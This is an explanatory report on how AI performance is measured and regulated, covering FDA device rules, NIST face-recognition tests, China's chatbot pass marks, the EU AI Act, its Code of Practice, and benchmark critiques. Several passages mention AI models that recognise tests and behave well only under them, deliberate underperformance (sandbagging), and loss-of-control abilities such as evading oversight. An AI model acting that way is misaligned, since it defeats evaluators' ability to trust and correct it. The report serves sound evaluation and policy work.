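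The maker may repeat a failed test only if an investigation finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this restriction, a company could keep testing inadequate updates until one passed by luck. If each had a 5% chance of passing and the company tested ten, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Testing them all on the same data brings back the problem of reuse, and the FDA asks makers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old.

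Makers do not have to submit a plan, and the guidance is not binding. But a maker that departs from its authorised plan will usually need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal.

### Monitoring after approval

A device can also get worse without any change to its software. Epic's sepsis alarm raised far more alerts when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the FDA warns that performance "may change or degrade over time" and recommends that makers have a plan for monitoring it. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA intends to finalise that guidance, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

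Monitoring after release is still the weakest part of the system. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that more than 1,600 AI devices have been authorised but regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use. The FDA has now awarded a contract to build a system to do this. The problem extends beyond medicine. A NIST report of March 2026, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring afterwards lacked validated methods and even common terms.

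Missed cases are also hard to detect. A clinic that uses an eye test sends the flagged patients to a specialist, who discovers the false alarms. The other patients go home, and nobody learns which of them had the disease. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people the program cleared were missed cases. A clinic that had a specialist examine 100 cleared patients from a similar group would expect to find about four missed cases, and a rise to six could easily be chance. Useful monitoring therefore has to pool results from many clinics and pay for examinations that most patients do not need.

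Generative AI will make performance harder for regulators to measure, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and a user can ask it almost anything. The Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before approval and monitor them afterwards.

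### Face recognition at a fixed threshold

Face recognition shows how testing works when one agency measures performance and others decide what is good enough. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, but does not approve or ban them. In searches of a photo database, NIST (2021) reports two error rates:

$$\text{FNIR}(N, R, T) \qquad \text{FPIR}(N, T)$$

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches that return somebody when the person is not in the database. Both rates depend on $N$, the number of people in the database, and $T$, the similarity score a match must reach. FNIR also depends on $R$, the number of candidates someone examines.

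Officials choose the threshold, $T$, to suit the work. A detective with a photograph of a suspect can set $T$ to zero and look through the 20 most similar faces. The search will return 20 people even if the suspect is not in the database, so the list is only a source of leads, and systems for this use should be compared by their miss rate. An automated system that checks travellers against a watch list needs a high threshold, because staff cannot examine candidates for everyone who walks past.

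Face recognition at passport control usually compares one traveller with one photograph. ROC (2025), a company that sells face recognition, quotes NIST results for visa photographs and live border pictures. They give the share of same-person pairs that an algorithm misses when it wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. Holding every algorithm to the same false match rate makes their miss rates comparable.

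The same error rate would be too high for a large search. According to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, NIST's largest current test uses a database of 12 million people. If a search compared a face with each of them separately at a false match rate of one in a million, it would return about 12 strangers on average. An official who applies a threshold from one-to-one tests to such searches could therefore cause many false alarms.

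Estimating such small rates requires a great many comparisons, but a modest set of photographs can supply them. Pictures of 2,450 different people give about 3 million pairs of strangers, which is the number that must be compared without a single error to support a claimed error rate of one in a million. These pairs are not independent, because each face appears in 2,449 of them, so the real uncertainty is greater than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

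NIST's own data have had faults. Some test pictures showed faces in profile, faces on T-shirts, tattoos of faces, or photographs on a wall behind the person. Correcting these faults lowered every algorithm's miss rate. It also changed a conclusion, as searches of databases with only recent photographs now came out more accurate than searches of databases with each person's photographs from over the years.

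Vendors advertise their positions in NIST's rankings, and a police force can reasonably use the rankings to shortlist algorithms. The force still has to set its own limits on misses and false alarms and test the algorithm on pictures from its own cameras, which may be of much lower quality than visa photographs.

### China's pass marks for generative AI

China has set numerical pass marks for chatbots and similar services in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the official registration of AI services.

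| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The standard's list of safety risks includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and the promotion of violence, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The two refusal tests work together much like sensitivity and specificity, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The questions in the second test must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

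The main text of the standard requires the 90% rate, while an appendix of reference methods gives the sample sizes and refusal limits. The Georgetown University translators of the English version think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts.

The pass mark applies to the measured rate, with no allowance for chance. A model with 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, although the lower bound from the formula above is 88.4%. A model whose true rate is 89% would pass about one time in six. If the standard required the lower bound to exceed 90%, a model would need about 915 acceptable answers.

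An overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If a bank of 2,000 has only 50 questions on one risk, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed all the others. A separate minimum pass rate for each risk would prevent this, but measuring each rate precisely would require more questions.

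Providers must update the questions at least once a month and assess the model again after important changes, which makes the test harder to memorise. But they can write their own questions, so two companies' scores are not comparable. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. Its instructions for building the assessment bank do not include keeping the two sets of questions separate, a precaution the FDA recommends for changes to medical devices. A provider could therefore pass partly by training on its own test.

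### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The official test put a car on rollers in a laboratory and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. The test was easy to detect because the car's wheels spun while the steering wheel hardly moved. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that checked the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the car used its full emissions controls. On the road it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

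The test measured a defined quantity against a strict limit, using a protocol that any laboratory could repeat. Its weakness was that the protocol was fixed, so the engineers knew exactly which conditions to look for. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap between test and road results by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring instruments on board.

The EPA responded by adding tests under other driving conditions, without telling carmakers what the tests would be. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. Road tests are harder to cheat but less repeatable, because traffic, hills and weather vary. The EU accepted this loss of precision and at first allowed road emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

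An AI developer could likewise build a system that behaves well only under test conditions. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a model may also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Searching a company's code for a forbidden instruction can expose a cheating carmaker, but it might find nothing in such a case. Unannounced tests and samples of real use would still help, as long as the model cannot tell them from ordinary requests.

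### Whether a passed test predicts later behaviour

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that successful safety tests depend on a causal theory connecting the test to later use. For example, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h, because physics predicts a smaller force. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning, the method behind modern AI, so regulators cannot know which test questions are representative.

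Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contained the word "help" and no safe one did, a toy that refused any sentence with "help" in it would get a perfect score. It would still answer a child who asked for bomb-making instructions without using the word. They conclude that no benchmark, however large, can show how such a system will behave in future. Unless there are major technical advances, they would require a person to approve its decisions wherever the risk is high.

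The argument is strong against tests whose authors invent the questions, but it does not hold for every test. A random sample can support a prediction about the population it came from even if nobody understands the mechanism. The IDx-DR trial's results could be used to estimate how many cases the program would miss among similar patients, photographed in the same way, without a theory of neural networks. The trial is an imperfect counterexample because the program first looks for kinds of damage that doctors already recognise, which makes it easier to understand than a chatbot. Without a causal theory, the result also gives little assurance about a different camera or group of patients.

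Before the toy goes on sale, nobody can take a random sample of what children will ask it. Afterwards, the maker can sample their conversations with the parents' consent. If reviewers found no dangerous answer in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one conversation in a thousand contains one. But if children held a million conversations a day with the toy, almost a thousand of them could still contain a dangerous answer, so the regulator would have to demand a far larger sample or keep the toy off the market.

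## Benchmarks in the EU AI Act and in official testing guidance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches legal consequences to measured performance in two ways. High-risk systems, such as software that detects skin cancer, must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" before a company may sell them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have extra duties. The criteria for identifying these models include computing power and benchmark results, so good results can lead to more regulation.

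### What "accuracy" means for high-risk systems

A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product, such as an MRI scanner, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, or if it is a safety component of such a product.

Article 15 contains the accuracy requirement. When the European Commission asked for technical standards, it described accuracy as a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy in Article 15 therefore differs from statistical accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. A melanoma program that flags nobody may be right about 99.8% of people, but it cannot detect melanoma.

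The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, usually assesses its own compliance and keeps documentation that the authorities can inspect. Some systems need an assessment by an outside body. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

### Four choices and who makes them

Whether a system counts as accurate enough depends on four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin's team identified. The Act regulates how providers make and document these choices more than it regulates the choices themselves.

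| Choice | What the Act fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The provider must name its metrics and justify them | Which metrics to use |
| Balance between metrics | The documentation must give accuracy for relevant groups of people as well as overall | Whether to combine metrics, and with what weights |
| Test data | The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose | How to draw the sample and estimate the uncertainty |
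| Acceptance threshold | The provider must define suitable thresholds before testing | The thresholds themselves |

Annex IV requires providers to justify their choice of metric but does not describe what counts as a sufficient justification. One provider of a cancer-detection system might report sensitivity because missed cancers do the most harm, and another might report overall accuracy because its competitors report it. An inspector would have to decide whether the second reason is good enough, often with less access to the system than the provider has.

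Suppose one melanoma program has 95% sensitivity and 75% specificity, and another has 80% and 90%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 85%, but the second misses four times as many cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each metric separately, which would reveal this difference. The provider would still have to decide which metric to prioritise, because only the first program would meet minimums of 90% for sensitivity and 70% for specificity, and only the second would meet minimums of 75% and 85%.

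Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training and test data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set of 50 light-skinned women and 50 dark-skinned men is half female and half dark-skinned, but contains no dark-skinned women. Even a well-balanced set can have too few cases. If a test set includes 200 people with melanoma, of whom 20 have dark skin and 10 are dark-skinned women, each missed case among those ten women lowers the measured sensitivity for their group by ten percentage points. Providers also have to decide whether to keep all of a patient's photographs together in either the training or the test data. Keeping them together gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the types of photograph.

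**Threshold.** Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, stops a provider from lowering its threshold after a disappointing result but lets it set a low one at the start. Human performance is an obvious guide, though the provider must decide whether to compare the system with an average dermatologist or the best. The appropriate threshold also depends on the system's role. Suppose a hospital's dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a general practitioner who refers suspicious moles. A program that replaces the yearly check should be better than the dermatologists, but one that only assists the general practitioner might be acceptable even if it performs less well. The Act also does not specify whether the measured value itself must exceed the threshold or whether the lower end of its confidence interval must, as in the IDx-DR eye trial.

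Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform metrics and thresholds cannot work for such different uses. Their conclusion is convincing for the Act as a whole, but less so for any one use. A standard for melanoma detectors alone could set a minimum sensitivity, and the FDA trial had numerical thresholds for a single eye test.

### The unfinished standard and the timetable

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may also show compliance in another way.

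The standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness and was still being drafted in January 2026. It is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will specify how much error is acceptable, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and experts do not agree on thresholds. Two technical reports in preparation, on computer vision and language tasks, are more specific, but the team expects them to leave the same questions open.

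Article 15(2) also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not oblige anyone to produce a benchmark by a certain date. In early 2026 it was unclear whether any were being developed.

The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were late. Much commentary on the Act still gives the original dates, so the current legal text is a more reliable source for providers. The high-risk rules did not yet apply when *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) appeared in February, so no court had ruled on what "appropriate" means.

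The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Legal reasoning, a requirement without a test

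The accuracy requirement applies to some AI used in courts. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can show whether a language model is good at doctrinal legal reasoning, the central part of this work. Most tests of legal AI cover supporting tasks like those a paralegal does.

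Doctrinal reasoning means working out what a legal text requires from the literal meaning of its words, their context in the law, and the purpose of the legislation. For example, "accuracy" in Article 15, read in its technical sense, would mean the share of right answers. But Annex IV calls for several metrics, and the Act's purpose is to keep unsafe systems off the market, which both favour a broader reading of accuracy as fitness for the intended task. A multiple-choice question could test whether a model picks that reading, but not whether the model can defend it. Good lawyers also disagree about the answers to many legal questions.

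Finck concludes that without a benchmark for doctrinal reasoning, the accuracy requirement cannot take on practical meaning for courts. That may be too strong, because the Act does not require a benchmark. A provider could ask experienced judges to grade a sample of the system's legal analyses alongside human ones, without telling them which is which. The provider would then need agreed grading criteria and evidence that different judges apply them consistently, and producing these is much of the work of building a benchmark.

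Buyers of legal AI tools have little evidence to rely on. Guha, Zhang and colleagues write in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists about the performance and risks of widely marketed legal AI tools, even though models have been known to invent cases.

### Which general-purpose models pose systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Benchmarks are one of the tools used to establish whether a model has them.

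The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would take just over 10<sup>25</sup>.

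The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, computing power, the number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. Evaluators may consider how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones and how independently it works. The Act does not name a benchmark or set a score.

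Computing power is easier to use as a legal threshold than a benchmark score because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Benchmark scores depend on prompts, tools and budgets, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to get the best performance from a model. A fixed score would also go out of date. The hardest tier of FrontierMath became saturated within 14 months, so a threshold that only the leading model could reach at first might soon have covered many ordinary models.

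The computing limit has a similar problem. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the limit within a few years. They urge the Commission to update the limit, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria based on capability.

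### What Appendix 3 asks of model evaluations

That guidance is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and a developer may show compliance with the Act by other means. The chapter covers four risks in particular, which are loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Besides benchmarks, it suggests simulations, attacks on the model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

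Appendix 3 sets the standard for the full evaluations that signatories must carry out before releasing a model. It requires three kinds of rigour:

- **Internal validity:** the results are right for the test setting. Evidence can include large enough samples, repeated runs, and precautions against test items entering the training data.
- **External validity:** the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers might document how the test environment differs from the real one.
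- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Testers must also bring out what the model can do, using prompts, tools, computing budget and further training if necessary. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse it. If a criminal group might retrain the model and give it hacking tools, a test with simple questions is not enough. A low token limit can also make a model look much worse at hacking than it is. Testers must also reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

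Under the appendix, relevant qualifications for evaluators include a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The evaluation team should have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Twenty working days is long enough for most evaluations. Signatories must test their safeguards under attack, in as much depth as their safety case requires. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones despite an early search or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

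This last exception depends directly on benchmark scores. A model can qualify only if it scores no higher than a reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. Developers therefore benefit from low scores, which reverses the usual incentive. Noise can also hide an increase in ability. If both models score 40% on the same 200 questions, the new one could plausibly be almost seven points better on similar questions. The Code therefore calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

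A chain of such comparisons could let risk increase gradually, as can happen with medical devices that reach the market by comparison with older ones. The Code limits this by requiring that a reference model either has gone through the full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code appeared.

Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and Appendix 3 contains no pass mark. The criteria include measurable tiers, at least one of which the signatory's models have not reached. Signatories must explain their criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

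### How well public benchmarks cover the regulated risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tested whether the benchmarks developers already report cover the Code's risks. They used 194,955 questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, BBQ, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Their list of risks had 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as making up facts. Experts labelled 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. The team compared three language models' labels with the experts' and had the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label all the questions. Its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

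The team then decided which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four main risks and added up the questions. The last column shows the abilities closest to each risk.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading, manipulating or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
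| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

Even the 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. It comes mostly from questions labelled as tests of hallucination, and for MMLU that often means any factual question a model could get wrong. Not knowing a fact, such as a date, is different from manipulating someone. One question can also have several labels, so adding up the labels can count it more than once.

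Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that language models make labelling mistakes, that six benchmarks do not cover the whole field, and that the Code does not define the links between abilities and risks. They argue that the gaps are too large for such errors to explain. But some of their choices made gaps likely. They left out SecureBio, a biological-risk test that OpenAI and Anthropic used, although it appears in their survey of developers' reports. They also left out confidential tests by outside evaluators, arguing that these are not part of public accountability.

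Their check of the labelling model provides little evidence about the rarest topics. The model labelled only 31 questions as hacking, so a sample of 597 had about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Some labels also look wrong. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, although the exam consists of academic questions with short answers. These labels account for more than half of the apparent coverage of CBRN risks, so the six benchmarks' true coverage of those risks is probably even lower.

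The number of questions is also a poor measure of coverage. MMLU contributes 115,700 questions, about eight times the number in its test set, apparently because the team included MMLU's practice questions. If a developer ran all of these plus 40 demanding hacking tasks, hacking would make up only 0.03% of the items, even though the developer might have tested it well.

The mapping does not exactly match the final Code, which has 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. The results are still good evidence that a developer cannot meet Appendix 3 by reporting these six benchmarks, but they do not show how much developers test in total.

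### Voluntary guidance from NIST and the international network

Several official documents explain how to test AI well without making any test compulsory. Three of them have different purposes:

| Document | Status | Intended users | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Technical staff who evaluate AI | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | Organisations that want to assess an AI system's effects | Designing an assessment for a particular use |
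| *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* | Published July 2026 | Independent evaluators | Running existing automated tests |

NIST's draft AI 800-2 has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) says the draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, stable tasks with answers that a tester can verify. They are less suited to tasks that are subjective, change over time, or involve people working with the system. The draft treats the decision whether to allow internet access as especially important because a model might look up the answers. It also advises evaluators not to claim more than the benchmark supports and to report uncertainty, for which NIST AI 800-3 offers statistical methods.

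The comment period for AI 800-2 closed in March. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide. The international guidance still cited the first draft in July.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) starts from an organisation's needs instead of a benchmark. It describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment from several "events" and "tools", which together produce data on what the organisation wants to measure. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could, for example, combine a medical benchmark with tests on its own records and observation of staff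 using the system. The hospital would learn more about its own situation, but its results would be hard to compare with those of other hospitals.

The July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It grew partly out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) noted that the preliminary consensus reflected much of its own work. The guidance gives more practical detail on elicitation. Before tuning prompts, an evaluator should set aside two to five items to explore by hand and keep them out of both the tuning set and the final test. Models being compared must be scored by the same rules, but their prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The network also recommends agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before the model arrives,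 which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

It warns that automation can distort what testers choose to measure, because they may prefer abilities that a computer can score easily. Evaluators should check automated scores against human judgements, read records of failed or strange runs, and report any signs that a model recognised the test.

The network's guidance refers to Appendix 3 of the EU's Code but covers only part of what the Code requires. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, behavioural tendencies and studies of how much a model helps people, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. An evaluator who followed it carefully could produce sound evidence of how well a model answers questions about viruses, but would need other methods to find out whether the model would help a novice make a virus despite its safeguards.

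## Academic benchmarking and regulatory measurement compared

Researchers and regulators often use the same metrics for different purposes. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which tests a model to assess the learning method that produced it, from application-centric evaluation, which is meant to predict what will happen when people use a model in a particular setting. They compare evaluating a model to judging a drinking glass, which depends on what the glass is for. A parent wants one that a toddler cannot break, while someone serving wine to their boss wants one that looks impressive.

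Academic papers mostly evaluate the learning method. One review covered 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Only 31 reported statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars or a similar measure. Only four of the 25 medical imaging papers tested a model on data unlike its training data. Testing on similar data is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but a hospital needs to know how a model performs on its own patients. The sample is small and predates today's chatbots, though Bean and colleagues later found a similar neglect of uncertainty in benchmarks for language models.

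Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that people make when they treat accuracy on a test set as a measure of fitness for use:

- Only the model's consequences matter, and not, for example, whether its makers had consent to use the training data.
- The model's inputs and the right answers capture everything relevant about the setting.
- Once the model has made a prediction, the input no longer matters. A car that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement has then made the same mistake as one that overlooks a pedestrian crossing the road.
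- A single number can express all the effects on people.
- All mistakes are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the cases that the model will meet.

A regulatory trial can avoid some of these problems. The IDx-DR eye trial set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, so it did not count missed cases and false alarms as the same kind of mistake, and it used photographs taken in ordinary clinics. But its pass criteria did not include whether the people the system flagged got treatment.

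### The two practices side by side

| | Academic benchmarking | Regulatory measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which method is better? | Is this product good enough for this use? |
| Object tested | A method or model, often in a research set-up | The product as sold, with its settings, equipment and instructions |
| Standard | Relative: the best score so far | Absolute: a minimum set in advance |
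| Choice of cases | Usually data that are easy to obtain | A sample of the people or situations the product will meet |
| Uncertainty | Often missing | Part of the pass rule |
| Openness | Items and code are usually public | The protocol is known, but the maker should not see the cases |
| Tester | The developer or other researchers | A maker under supervision, or an outside body, that answers for the result |
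| Cost of a wrong result | Wasted research, which later work can correct | Harm to users, or a good product kept off the market |

Regulation in practice often does less than the right-hand column describes. The FDA judges most AI devices by comparing them with an older product, and China's chatbot standard does not account for chance.

The consequences of a wrong result explain many of the other differences. If a researcher ranks two methods in the wrong order, colleagues can rerun the public test and publish a correction. If a regulator approves a device that misses cancers, the device may harm many people before anyone notices. Refusing a good device harms the people it would have helped. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance how much risk of each mistake to accept.

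It is harder to decide how open a test should be. Hutchinson and colleagues note that software engineers can usually see their tests and often write them, whereas machine-learning researchers are not supposed to look at the test data in case they fit their models to it. A regulator can combine the two approaches by publishing the procedure and keeping the test cases secret. Makers then know what they have to achieve, but outsiders cannot check the answers used for scoring.

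### A detector that ranks first and fails

Suppose two companies sell programs that look for cancer in scans. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 and, at the threshold its maker has set, a sensitivity of 82%. Detector B has an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 91%. A regulator requires the lower 95% confidence bound to be at least 85% for sensitivity and at least 70% for specificity. The specificities in this table assume that each detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for people with cancer and one for people without.

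| | A as sold | B as sold | A with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Specificity | 92% | 77% | 84% |

In a trial of 200 people with cancer and 800 without, B would find 182 of the cancers. Its lower bounds would be about 88% for sensitivity and 75% for specificity, so it would pass. A, which leads the leaderboard, would find 164 cancers and fail.

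A leads because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a hospital uses the one the maker set. Hutchinson and colleagues quote a warning that AUROC "cannot be interpreted as having any relevance to any particular classifier". They accept that it can be useful for judging a learning method, but for applications they recommend reporting precision and recall at a range of thresholds.

A's maker could object, with some justification, that the regulator rejected the better program because of a setting that takes a minute to change. With a lower threshold, A should match B's sensitivity and wrongly flag 16% of healthy people instead of 23%, or roughly 700 fewer in every 10,000. The leaderboard correctly ranked A as better at separating healthy and sick people.

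But the last column of the table is a forecast for an untested product, and real scores may not follow bell curves. If the maker chooses the new threshold after seeing the trial results, it can adjust the threshold until both figures meet their minimums for those particular 1,000 people. A detector that is slightly too weak would then have an extra chance to pass. The new threshold would also double A's false alarms, and radiologists who see more false alarms may begin to dismiss correct warnings.

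The changed product therefore needs a new test, though not necessarily a full new trial. The maker could set the threshold and then run the program on stored scans that were not used to choose that threshold. Only a test with radiologists would show how they respond to the extra alarms. In the United States, a maker that expects to adjust the threshold could include the change and its test in a predetermined change control plan.

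### The case for academic benchmarks in regulation

A trial of this kind would be too slow and expensive for some regulatory decisions. The European Commission, for example, needs to know which general-purpose models have the "high-impact capabilities" that can bring extra duties under the AI Act. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using a basket of existing academic benchmarks.

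They combine the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum along which models differ most. In their example, based on more than 30 models and four benchmarks, the sum is

$$\text{score} = 2.60\,K + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,M + 1.98\,C - 5.25$$

Here $K$ is the model's share of right answers on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test), $G$ its share on GPQA Diamond, $M$ its share on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and $C$ its share on the programming benchmark HumanEval. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99.

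A model that got 70%, 50%, 50% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score 1.14 and be included. If it answered ten fewer of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, it would score 0.97 and be excluded. As with any threshold, small differences can change how a model near the line is classified.

Under the proposal, a benchmark would be too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Testing can end early for weak models, such as those that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. Developers usually run these benchmarks anyway.

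Results would be comparable, because the regulator would specify the prompts, the temperature and the number of runs. An expert group could replace benchmarks and thresholds every six months, much faster than legislators can amend a law.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also cite Salaudeen and Hardt's evidence that rankings carry over between datasets. That evidence comes from retrained image classifiers, so it only indirectly supports a claim about finished language models. Still, deciding whether a model is above or below GPT-4o requires only a comparison, and benchmarks are better for comparing models than for predicting their performance in use.

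A model's general ability does not fully determine how dangerous it is, however. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model with moderate general ability might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes adding benchmarks that test for harmful behaviour, and running the expensive ones only on models that pass a capability threshold or serve high-risk uses. The popular benchmarks cannot test for this adequately because they contain very few questions on the most dangerous abilities, as Prandi and colleagues found. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the risks.

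### The case against

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the same Joint Research Centre, conclude that quantitative benchmarks are not currently suited to being the only, or even the main, source of safety assurances. They started from Raji and colleagues' critique of general benchmarks and followed citations to works published between 2014 and 2024. Because they selected works that mainly criticise benchmarks, their review is good evidence of what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

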